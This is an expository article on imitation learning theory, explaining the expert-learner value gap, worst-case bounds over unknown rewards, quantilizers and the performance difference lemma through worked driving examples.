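# The value gap between expert and learner under an unobserved reward, and the role of the learner's state distribution

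## What is the value gap between an expert and a learner?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert instead of pursuing a stated objective. The expert may be a human driver, a robot's operator, a slow planning program, or a large language model whose outputs a smaller model copies. The approach suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily reduce to a formula. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrating a robotic grasp is simple, while designing a reward that produces one can be hard. Users will judge the learner by how well it does the task, and only indirectly by how closely it copies the expert. The value gap is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, so it measures how far the learner falls short of the expert at the task itself.

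### States, actions and policies

A drive along a road can be divided into H short steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the car is in some state, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including its position in the lane, its speed and the bend ahead. The driver chooses an action, such as turning the wheel, and a transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state. This rule reflects the physics of the car and the road and the behaviour of other traffic, and it is the same whoever drives.

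A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may differ from step to step. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_H, a_H of states and actions. A reward function r_h(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s at step h. This setting is called an episodic Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

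Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied almost exactly this case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their learner copied a human player to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using features of the screen image as input.

### Value, Q-values and the state distribution

The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over one episode:

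J(π) = E_π[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H ]

The average runs over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. A Q-value is the same kind of average from a given point onwards. It fixes the state and the action at step h and lets π choose everything afterwards:

Q_h^π(s, a) = E_π[ r_h + … + r_H | s_h = s, a_h = a ]

The state distribution is the probability of finding the policy in state s at step h:

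d_h^π(s) = Pr_π[ s_h = s ]

It depends on what the policy did at steps 1 to h − 1, so two drivers on the same road can have quite different distributions by the end of it. With it, the value becomes a sum over the states that the policy actually visits:

J(π) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h^π(s) Σ_a π_h(a | s) r_h(s, a)

Let H be 100, and let the reward be 1 for each step at which the car is in its lane and 0 otherwise. The expert never leaves the lane, so J(π_E) = 100. The learner drives exactly like the expert except at a bend at step 40, where it turns too late with probability 0.1. The car then slides into a ditch and stays there. Up to step 40, both state distributions put all their weight on the lane. From step 41, the learner's distribution puts 0.9 on the lane and 0.1 on the ditch, so its value is 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 94. At the bend, the Q-value of the correct turn under the expert's policy is 61, for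 step 40 and the sixty steps after it. The Q-value of the late turn is 1.

### The gap, and what the learner never observes

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define the quantity to be minimised as

J(π_E) − J(π)

where π_E is the expert's policy and π the learner's. In the driving example it is 100 − 94 = 6.

Both terms of the value gap, J(π_E) and J(π), use the same reward function, but the learner observes only states and actions. This holds even when the learner can act in the environment. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), such a learner submits an action and receives the next state but not the reward. The transition rule is usually unknown too. The learner therefore cannot compute either value, before or after training.

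*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pure imitation from two settings in which the learner observes more. In one, it has expert advice and also observes rewards. In the other, called "value feedback", it observes the expert's Q-value for the action taken. Either signal would show the late-turning driver that going into the ditch lowers its return, whereas a list of the expert's states and actions would not.

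*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures the learner's shortfall against the expert's value rather than the best achievable value, on the grounds that the optimal policy is not defined without known costs. It takes the worst case of this shortfall over a set of possible costs. Strictly, an optimal policy does exist once we assume a hidden reward, but the learner has no evidence about which policy that is, whereas it has plenty of evidence about the expert.

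The value gap has no standard name. Swamy and colleagues call it the imitation gap, Rajaraman and colleagues the suboptimality, Viano and colleagues the suboptimality gap, and Foster and colleagues the rollout regret. *RAIL* (2026), which studies teachers and students with different observations, uses both "imitation gap" and "performance gap". It also replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

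"Suboptimality" and "regret" also have other meanings in related work. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire use "suboptimality" for the difference in value between the best possible policy and the expert's. Ross and colleagues use "regret" as in online learning, for the average loss over rounds of training minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. The term "value gap" avoids confusion with either meaning. Ross and colleagues also use costs instead of rewards, so they minimise J and the difference changes sign. They write T for the horizon H.

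### A gap can be zero, negative or a matter of luck

The definition does not require the expert to be good. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, so a gap of zero means only that the learner performs as well as the expert it copied. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, criticized an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng for this limitation. The algorithm matched the expert's average score on a list of known features, which guaranteed that the apprentice would do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

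Their remedy was to assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, though not how much each feature matters. A policy that beats the expert on every feature then earns more reward whatever the true weights are, so the value gap is negative. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case margin over the expert, and they prove that this margin is never below zero.

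*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an imitator has no way to improve on the expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. That looks wrong as a general rule. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players rated up to a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The transcripts contained moves and results but no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. When the sampling temperature was set very low, so that a model almost always picked its most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass its ceiling.

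This happens because weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move acts as a majority vote that cancels many of the blunders. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model that samples from the imitated distribution itself cannot beat the best of its sources, though the proof treats each decision as a separate prediction rather than a step in a game. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so an exact copy of the pooled players earns their average reward. The negative gap therefore came from copying the players less faithfully. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways to get a negative gap. A model can combine specialists who mostly produce data within their own specialities, or it can generalise from varied examples to new combinations of skills. In all of these cases the improvement depends on some structure in the data or in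 the designer's knowledge, so plain imitation does not guarantee a negative gap, even though the definition allows one.

The gap is also random, because the learner's policy depends on which demonstrations it received, and J averages only over what happens during an episode. Suppose ice covers the road at step 50 in one drive out of twenty, and the learner trains on twenty recorded drives. The chance that none of those drives is icy is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. Suppose also that a learner that never saw ice slides off the road for the remaining fifty steps, while one that did see it copes perfectly. The gap is then 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for the first learner and 0 for the second.

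The gap averages about 0.9 over collections, but no actual learner has a gap of that size. Theorists therefore prove two kinds of guarantee. One bounds the average gap, J(π_E) − E[J(π)]. The other bounds the gap itself with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen small δ. In the icy example, a bound that holds with at least 95 per cent probability could be no lower than 2.5.

### The scale of the reward

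A gap of 6 is small if the total reward in an episode can reach 100, and impossible if it can reach only 1. Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the gap by the same constant, while adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the gap, since both drivers receive the extra. Interpreting a gap therefore requires fixing the reward range R, the largest total reward an episode can give. In the setting that papers call dense reward, each step gives up to 1, so R = H. When only the outcome counts, as when a grader marks a language model's final answer right or wrong, R = 1.

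The late-turning driver shows how much the gap depends on the kind of reward. The table gives its gap under both kinds, on the original road and on a road ten times as long, where the bend comes at step 400 and the chance of missing it is still 0.1. The outcome reward is 1 if the car finishes in its lane.

| Road | Reward | J(π_E) | J(π) | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100 | 1 per step in lane | 100 | 94 | 6 |
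| H = 100 | 1 for finishing in lane | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H = 1,000 | 1 per step in lane | 1,000 | 940 | 60 |
| H = 1,000 | 1 for finishing in lane | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under dense reward, the gap grows tenfold with the horizon, but only because of the unit of measurement. The driver still misses one bend in one drive out of ten.

For this reason Foster and colleagues and Viano and colleagues cap the total reward before they discuss the horizon. The practice comes from reinforcement learning theory, where *Open Problem* (2018) observed that recent results showed no dependence on the horizon "except at a superficial level", and asked whether the assumptions behind those results had hidden the real difficulty. A standard bound on the gap is proportional to R × H × (training loss). The same bound grows quadratically with the horizon if R = H and linearly if R = 1, so a claim that imitation gets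 quadratically worse on long tasks means little unless R is specified.

### Training loss is a different quantity

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate. It treats the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. In the basic version the loss is the fraction of recorded steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's; for experts that act at random, and for language models, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving low probability to what the expert did. On fresh drives by the expert, the corresponding quantity is the per-step error:

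ε = (1/H) Σ_h Pr[ learner's action at s_h ≠ expert's action at s_h ], with s_h drawn from the expert's state distribution

This formula includes neither the reward nor the learner's own states. The late-turning driver has ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001, and under dense reward its gap is 6. If the ditch were replaced with a kerb that returned the car to its lane after one step outside, ε would still be 0.001, since the learner would disagree with the expert as often as before, but the gap would fall to 0.1. The two gaps differ only because of what happens after the mistake, and the expert's recordings contain no mistakes to learn from.

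A learner can also disagree with the expert often and still have no value gap. In the classification paper, Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert that picks at random between two actions in every state. A learner that always takes the first action disagrees with the expert half the time, which is a poor result for a classifier. But since the expert is optimal, both actions must be optimal, so the learner's value gap is zero.

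Ross and colleagues call the training loss a surrogate for the true cost. They note that the two can be the same, for instance when the only aim is to predict what the expert would do. Even then, behaviour cloning averages the loss over the states the expert visits, while the learner's performance depends on the average over the states the learner visits. How much these averages can differ, and how errors then compound, depends on the task.

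### Offline and online imitation

In offline imitation, the learner gets only a fixed set of the expert's trajectories. It cannot try out its policy or query the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues call this the no-interaction setting, and behaviour cloning is the dominant method for it.

In online imitation, also called interactive or active imitation, the learner's own policy produces the states during each training episode, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in those states. The learner still doesn't observe rewards. In the driving example, the offline learner has no data about the ditch because the expert never goes there. An online learner that slides into the ditch finds out how the expert would try to get out, but not how much reward it lost by sliding in.

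## How can the gap be bounded when nobody knows the reward?

Theorists who cannot observe the reward can still check a learner against every reward that it might plausibly face. Write J_r(π) for the value of a policy π when the reward is r, and suppose that the true reward r* belongs to some class F of candidates. Whatever r* is, the gap cannot exceed the gap under the candidate that makes the learner look worst:

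J_{r*}(π_E) − J_{r*}(π) ≤ max over r in F of [ J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) ]

The right-hand side does not contain r*, so computing it requires only the class F and the behaviour of the two policies. If it is zero, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in F. Most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding which rewards belong in F.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward for driving well. They could, however, list things that matter, such as collisions, lane choice and the distance to the next car. They treated each as a feature φ_i(s), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state s, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w.

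Adding up the features over an episode gives a policy's feature expectations:

Φ(π) = E_π[ φ(s_1) + … + φ(s_H) ]

The value of the policy is then w·Φ(π). If the vector w has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gap:

J(π_E) − J(π) = w·[Φ(π_E) − Φ(π)] ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Φ(π_E) − Φ(π)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(π_E) − Φ(π)‖

The unknown weights have dropped out, and only the distance between two measurable vectors is left. (Abbeel and Ng work with an endless task and discounted rewards, but the argument is the same.)

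Suppose a drive has ten steps and two features, one for being in the right-hand lane and one for travelling at top speed. The expert spends 8 steps in the right-hand lane and 2 at top speed, so its feature expectations are (8, 2). The learner's are (7, 4). The difference is (1, −2), so the gap is at most its length, √5, or about 2.24. The worst case occurs at weights of roughly (0.45, −0.89), which would suit a passenger who likes the right-hand lane and strongly dislikes speed. The gap is 1 if only the lane counts, with w = (1, 0), and −2 if only speed counts, with w = (0, 1), which means the learner does better than the expert under that reward.

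Abbeel and Ng state a slightly stricter condition, that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1. The worst weights are then (0, −1), and the worst gap is 2. Their algorithm uses the looser condition because it leads to a simple geometric problem. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. A random mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations close to the expert's.

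"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests this in a simulated highway, where one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. No true reward was specified, so the paper could not report a value gap, but it gives feature expectations, as shares of driving time, for six of its fifteen features. On those six, the distance between demonstrator and learner works out to about 0.05 for a careful style and about 0.19 for one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. So for any reward that weights only those six features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the careful learner's average reward per step is within about 0.05 of the demonstrator's, though the demonstrator's average is itself estimated from two minutes of driving.

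### From a list of features to any reward at all

Mathematicians call the largest difference in averages over a class of functions an integral probability metric. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes it as the largest difference in expectation that one can achieve by observing two random quantities through a function from the class. Each class gives its own distance between probability distributions. Functions with a limit on their slope give the Wasserstein distance, for example, and functions with a limit only on their size give the total variation distance, which for two distributions p and q is

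TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|

It lies between 0, when the distributions are identical, and 1, when they never overlap.

Total variation is what comes out if the designer assumes nothing about the reward except that each step pays between 0 and 1. To derive this, let d_h^π(s, a) = d_h^π(s) π_h(a | s) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. A policy's value is the sum of these probabilities times the rewards, so

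J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} [ d_h^{π_E}(s, a) − d_h^π(s, a) ] r_h(s, a)

The reward that makes this largest pays 1 wherever the bracket is positive, that is, wherever the expert goes more often than the learner, and 0 everywhere else. What remains at each step is the sum of the positive brackets. Since both distributions sum to 1, the positive brackets and the negative ones cancel exactly, so the positive ones make up half the total of the absolute differences. That half is the total variation distance, and therefore

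max over r of [ J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) ] = Σ_h TV( d_h^{π_E}, d_h^π )

This is an equality, so without further assumptions about the reward nobody can improve on it.

We can check this with the late-turning driver from the previous section. Its distance from the expert is 0 up to step 39 and 0.1 at every step from then on, first because of the turn and then because of the ditch. The distances add up to 0.1 + 60 × 0.1 = 6.1, while the true gap is 6. The extra 0.1 arises because the worst-case reward also gives credit for the correct turn itself. If a kerb returns the car to its lane after one step outside, the sum falls to 0.2 and the true gap to 0.1. If only the last step can carry a reward, only the last distance counts, and on the original road it equals the outcome-reward gap of 0.1.

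So the bound, unlike the per-step error, depends on what happens after a mistake. But using it requires knowing the learner's own state distribution. Recordings of the expert don't contain that distribution, so algorithms that match distributions usually act in the environment.

*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) lets rewards run from −1 to 1, so its version of the identity has the full sum of absolute differences instead of half of it. The paper also describes a harder setting for this approach, in which members of a population affect one another and replacing every expert with a copy of the learner can change the transition rule itself. In that case, the paper's upper bounds for the standard methods grow exponentially with the horizon.

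Many imitation algorithms minimise another measure of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. These are all φ-divergences, and *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009) proves that total variation is the only non-trivial φ-divergence that is also an integral probability metric. None of the others is therefore a worst-case gap over any class of rewards. To get a guarantee from them, one first has to bound total variation with an inequality such as Pinsker's, which usually makes the guarantee looser.

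Recent proofs still rest on the same device. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that produces a policy π^k and a candidate reward r^k in each of K rounds. It splits the average gap under the true reward into two parts:

(average over k of the gap of π^k under r*, minus its gap under r^k) + (average over k of the gap of π^k under r^k)

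One part is large if the chosen rewards did not expose faults that the true reward would have penalised, and the other if the policies did badly even on the chosen rewards. Lower bounds also use the worst case. To show that some shortfall is unavoidable, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) picks the reward that maximises the gap over the parameters it allows.

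### Matching the value without finding the reward

An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what the expert wants and then optimises that, but more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified their abundance as a key issue. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the trivial example of a reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. In the driving example, a reward for staying in the lane and a reward for making the correct turn at step 40 both explain the expert perfectly, but they differ on nearly everything else.

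Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more demonstrations alone cannot reveal it. They find an exception for experts whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Observing such an expert pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant, but few sets of demonstrations include this variation.

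The value gap can be small even if nobody identifies the reward. If Φ(π) = Φ(π_E), the gap is w·0 = 0 for every w, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations doesn't need to know the weights. A learner that instead guesses the zero reward and optimises it might drive into the ditch. One step of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, but they note that its guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, and they offer no guarantee for the weights it finds along the way.

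In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reads Abbeel and Ng's procedure as a contest between a classifier and an imitator. The classifier searches for a weighted sum of features that separates the expert from every policy tried so far, and the imitator searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. On this reading, Abbeel and Ng's reward function is a test for the expert, and their method is mimicry even though it contains a reward and a reinforcement learner. It will never do better than the expert (beyond the small tolerance at which it stops), and it will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. The highway experiment supports this reading. One demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, with collisions in 6.0 per cent of the driving time. The learner also kept to the middle lane,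 with collisions in 5.4 per cent.

Christiano also describes how the contest can go wrong when the imitator is less capable than the expert. Suppose a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot learn to do so. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects stars is human. A learner trained to satisfy that rule may score very few points, although it could have matched the human's score by other means. He proposes that the human inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the classifier has to find some other difference. He disagrees with the common objection that mimicry cannot exceed human level, since the demonstrators can themselves use AI systems. His own concern is that copying how someone reaches a goal is often harder than reaching it.

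### When the designer knows the signs

Syed and Schapire make it possible for the learner to beat the expert, rather than only mimic it, by restricting the class of rewards. They allow only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer must define each feature so that more of it is better. In the ten-step drive, if speed is known to be good, the worst weights for the learner are (1, 0), and the worst-case gap falls from 2.24 to 1. A different learner with feature expectations (9, 3) would beat the expert by 1 under every permitted weighting.

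They set this up as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses the weights, and the payoff to the learner is its advantage over the expert:

v* = max over π of min over w of w·[Φ(π) − Φ(π_E)]

Here the learner may choose a random mixture of policies, and it commits to one before the opponent chooses the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the opponent chose first. The learner could then answer with an optimal policy for those weights, which would do at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative. To find a good mixture, the algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the learner compares worst with the expert and computes the best policy for the new weights.

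In their driving simulator, the features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One expert drove fast, was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied that rate exactly, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road whenever it could. Abbeel and Ng's method again matched the expert, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

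The improvement comes entirely from what the designer knows about the signs. Syed and Schapire show that if a designer is unsure about them and includes each feature together with its negative, v* becomes zero and the algorithm goes back to copying the expert. In the example, allowing speed to have a negative weight raises the worst-case gap of the learner with (7, 4) from 1 to 2. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

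### The size of the class

The table collects the worst-case gaps for that same learner, against the expert's (8, 2), under each assumption.

| Candidate rewards | Worst-case gap | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features, w ≥ 0 and summing to 1 | Largest shortfall on one feature | 1 |
| Weighted features, absolute weights summing to at most 1 | Largest difference on one feature | 2 |
| Weighted features, length of w at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations | 2.24 |
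| Any reward from 0 to 1 at each step | Sum of total variation distances | Between 2 and 10, depending on the states |

A class that is too small may leave out the true reward, and then the bound need not hold. Suppose the expert slows down for cyclists and the learner does not, and no feature depends on cyclists. The learner can match every feature and get a certified gap of zero while its true gap is large. If the features miss the true reward by at most e at each step, each policy's total over H steps can be off by eH, so the true gap can exceed the bound by as much as 2eH. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate when e is small, but an error of 0.1 per step over 100 steps allows an extra gap of 20.

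Enlarging the class removes that risk but makes the bound pessimistic. In the earlier example, the expert picks at random between two optimal actions in every state. Suppose both actions lead to the same next state. A learner that always takes one of them is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the expert at every step. The bound over 100 steps is 50, even though the true gap is zero, because the largest class includes a reward that is positive only for the other action, and the demonstrations don't rule it out.

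A large class also needs more data, because the learner has to estimate the expert's average for every function in it. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states. They also ran experiments on a 128 by 128 grid, with 64 square regions as the features. Only a few regions carried a reward, and the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which ones.

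How much the pessimism matters in practice depends on the task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* that distribution-matching algorithms can nearly equal the expert at simulated walking over 1,000 steps after a single demonstration. The classic worst-case argument bounds the gap by the error in estimating the expert's distribution, and with one demonstration it gives only the trivial bound H. They found that this error could be large while the actual gap was very small. They proved that on a class of tasks where a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, a method based on total variation has a gap that does not grow with the horizon. To match the expert at later steps, the learner must choose correctly at earlier ones, even in states that the demonstrations never reached. They also constructed tasks in which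 no state leads to any other, and there the worst-case bound is accurate up to a constant factor. A less cautious designer could weight the candidate rewards by their probability instead of preparing for the worst one.

### Costs with no upper limit

Every bound so far assumes a ceiling on the reward or the weights. That is awkward for rare disasters, where the designer may have no idea how large the loss could be. Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, contains a bound that needs no ceiling. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation where Taylor worked.) Let c(a) be an unknown cost that is never negative, and suppose that the learner takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the expert, so that π(a) ≤ π_E(a)/q for every a. Then

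E_π[c] = Σ_a π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a π_E(a) c(a) = E_{π_E}[c] / q

The learner's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expert's for any cost function. The condition can't be weakened, because if the ratio exceeded its limit for some action, the bound would fail for a cost function that is nonzero only on that action.

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions an expert might take by a known but imperfect measure of success, and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the expert's, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

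The quantilizer bound differs most from a total variation bound when disasters are rare. Suppose the expert crashes once in 100,000 drives and a crash costs 1,000,000, so its expected cost per drive is 10. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is then at most ten times that, or 100. A learner at a total variation distance of only 0.001 from the expert could crash about once in 1,000 drives, which would make its expected cost about 1,000.

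The bound requires that the unknown part of the objective never be positive. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into a known reward and an unknown one, and assumes that the demonstrations average at least −k on the unknown part. If the unknown part can never be positive, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q on it. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee, and every other strategy can do infinitely badly. This is because an expert's modest average may include large harms offset by large benefits, and a learner that shifts the probabilities may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

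In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the known reward. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and the theoretical guarantee applied to a different one.

Over a whole episode the ratio compounds. If the learner may take each action up to 1/q times as often as the expert in every state, the transition probabilities cancel from the ratio for a complete trajectory, and what is left is a product of H factors:

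Pr_π(trajectory) / Pr_{π_E}(trajectory) = Π_h π_h(a_h | s_h) / π_{E,h}(a_h | s_h) ≤ q^(−H)

Suppose an expert chooses between two lanes by a fair coin flip at every step, and a learner always chooses the left lane. The learner takes no action more than twice as often as the expert, so q = 0.5. But if the reward penalizes only drives that stay in the left lane for all 100 steps, the expert is penalized with probability 2^(−100) and the learner every time, so the learner's expected penalty is about 10^30 times the expert's. To keep this ratio down to 10 for the whole episode, the learner would have to stay within a factor of about 1.023 of the expert's action probabilities at each step. Quantilizing complete plans instead, by choosing at random from the best tenth of them, keeps the ratio to at most 10 however long the episode is.

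*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) replaces the unknown cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty at each step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy. The relevant ratio is then that of d_h^π(s, a) to d_h^{π_E}(s, a) at each step, which can be far smaller than the ratio for complete trajectories. If the state includes only the current lane, the left-lane driver's ratio is never more than 4. After the first step, the expert is in the left lane with probability 1/2 and chooses it again with probability 1/2, so the expert's probability of doing both is 1/4, while the learner's is 1. If the state also includes how long the car has been in that lane, the ratio at step 100 is again 2^100.

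## How do the states each policy visits enter the gap?

The bounds in the previous section compare the expert's state distribution with the learner's, so using them requires knowing both. The performance difference lemma gives the exact value gap using only one policy's state distribution. It averages, over that distribution, the differences between the two policies' action probabilities, weighted by the other policy's Q-values.

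Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the version of the lemma that most later papers cite. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, also point to an equation in Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming. Kakade and Langford were studying how far a reinforcement learner's current policy was from the best one, not imitation, but their lemma holds for any two policies in the same environment.

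### Replacing the expert one step at a time

Write V_h^π(s) for the expected reward from step h onwards when policy π starts in state s. It is the average of the Q-values over the actions that π might take there:

V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^π(s, a)

The lemma then states that

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h^π(s) [ V_h^{π_E}(s) − Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^{π_E}(s, a) ]

The bracket is the value lost when the learner chooses the action at step h in state s and the expert acts from step h + 1 onward. The formula averages this loss over the states the learner visits at each step, then adds the averages across steps.

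Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove it with a series of shared drives. Suppose the learner drives for the first k steps and the expert drives the rest, and let J_k be the value of this arrangement. Then J_0 is the expert's value and J_H is the learner's, so

J(π_E) − J(π) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H)

The sum telescopes, so all the intermediate values cancel. Each difference J_{h−1} − J_h compares two drives. In both, the learner acts through step h − 1, so both earn the same average reward until then and reach step h with the state distribution d_h^π. At step h, the expert acts in the first drive and the learner acts in the second. From step h + 1, the expert acts in both. The difference is therefore the bracketed term averaged over d_h^π, and adding up the H differences gives the lemma.

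The proof does not require the expert to be optimal. In a state where the learner's action is better than the expert's, the bracket is negative and reduces the gap.

For the late-turning driver from the first section, only the bend contributes to the gap. The gap is 0.1 × (61 − 1) = 6, where 61 and 1 are the expert's Q-values for turning correctly and turning late.

The drivers can also swap places. If the expert drives the first k steps and the learner drives the rest, the same argument gives

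J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h^{π_E}(s) [ Σ_a π_{E,h}(a | s) Q_h^π(s, a) − V_h^π(s) ]

This version, the expert-state form, averages over the expert's states and uses the learner's Q-values. The earlier version is the learner-state form. Both forms equal the value gap exactly, so they always give the same total, but they usually divide it differently among the steps.

Kakade and Langford prove the formula without shared drives. They add and subtract one policy's value at every state along the other policy's trajectory, then regroup the terms so that each step contributes its reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. Their task never ends and discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the same formula by expanding the gap one step at a time, and leaves the finite-horizon version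 as an exercise.

### A road three steps long

Let H be 3. On the road, staying gives a reward of 1 and keeps the car there. Swerving gives a reward of 0 and puts the car in a ditch, where every later reward is 0. The expert always stays, so its value is 3. The learner swerves with probability 0.1 whenever it is on the road. It receives the first reward with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.81 and the third with probability 0.729, so its value is 2.439 and the gap is 0.561.

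For the learner-state form, the expert's Q-values for staying on the road are 3, 2 and 1 at the three steps, and its Q-value for a swerve is always 0. A swerve therefore reduces value by 3, 2 or 1 at the first, second or third step. The learner is still on the road at those steps with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.81. In the ditch no action changes anything, so the bracket is zero there.

In the expert-state form, the car is on the road with probability 1 at every step, because the expert never leaves it. The losses now come from the learner's Q-values, which are easiest to calculate backwards from step 3. At step 3, staying is worth 1. At step 2, it is worth 1.9, which is 1 plus the 0.9 that the learner earns on average at step 3. At step 1, it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9, or 2.71. Swerving is worth 0 at every step.

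| Step | Learner-state form | Expert-state form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.1 × 2.71 = 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 | 1 × 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.81 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.081 | 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Total | 0.561 | 0.561 |

Each product is the probability of being on the road, times the probability of swerving there, times the expected reward lost by swerving. In the learner-state column, the probability of being on the road shrinks with each step because the learner may already have swerved. In the expert-state column, that probability stays at 1, but an early swerve loses 2.71 rather than 3 because the learner might have swerved later anyway.

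The learner-state column can also be understood by following individual drives. Ten per cent of drives go into the ditch at step 1 and lose 3, another 9 per cent go in at step 2 and lose 2, and another 8.1 per cent go in at step 3 and lose 1. On a longer road, the same kind of terms can add up to a loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

### What each form needs, and what stays unknown

Swamy and colleagues, comparing the two forms, point out that the learner-state form requires both access to the environment and an expert who answers queries. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because someone has to run the learner, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what it would do in them. The expert's Q-values are still unknown, since the learner never sees a reward, but they are a fixed target because the expert's policy does not change while the learner trains. Viano and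 colleagues assume that the expert's Q-function belongs to a known class and take the worst case over that class at each step, as the previous section did with rewards.

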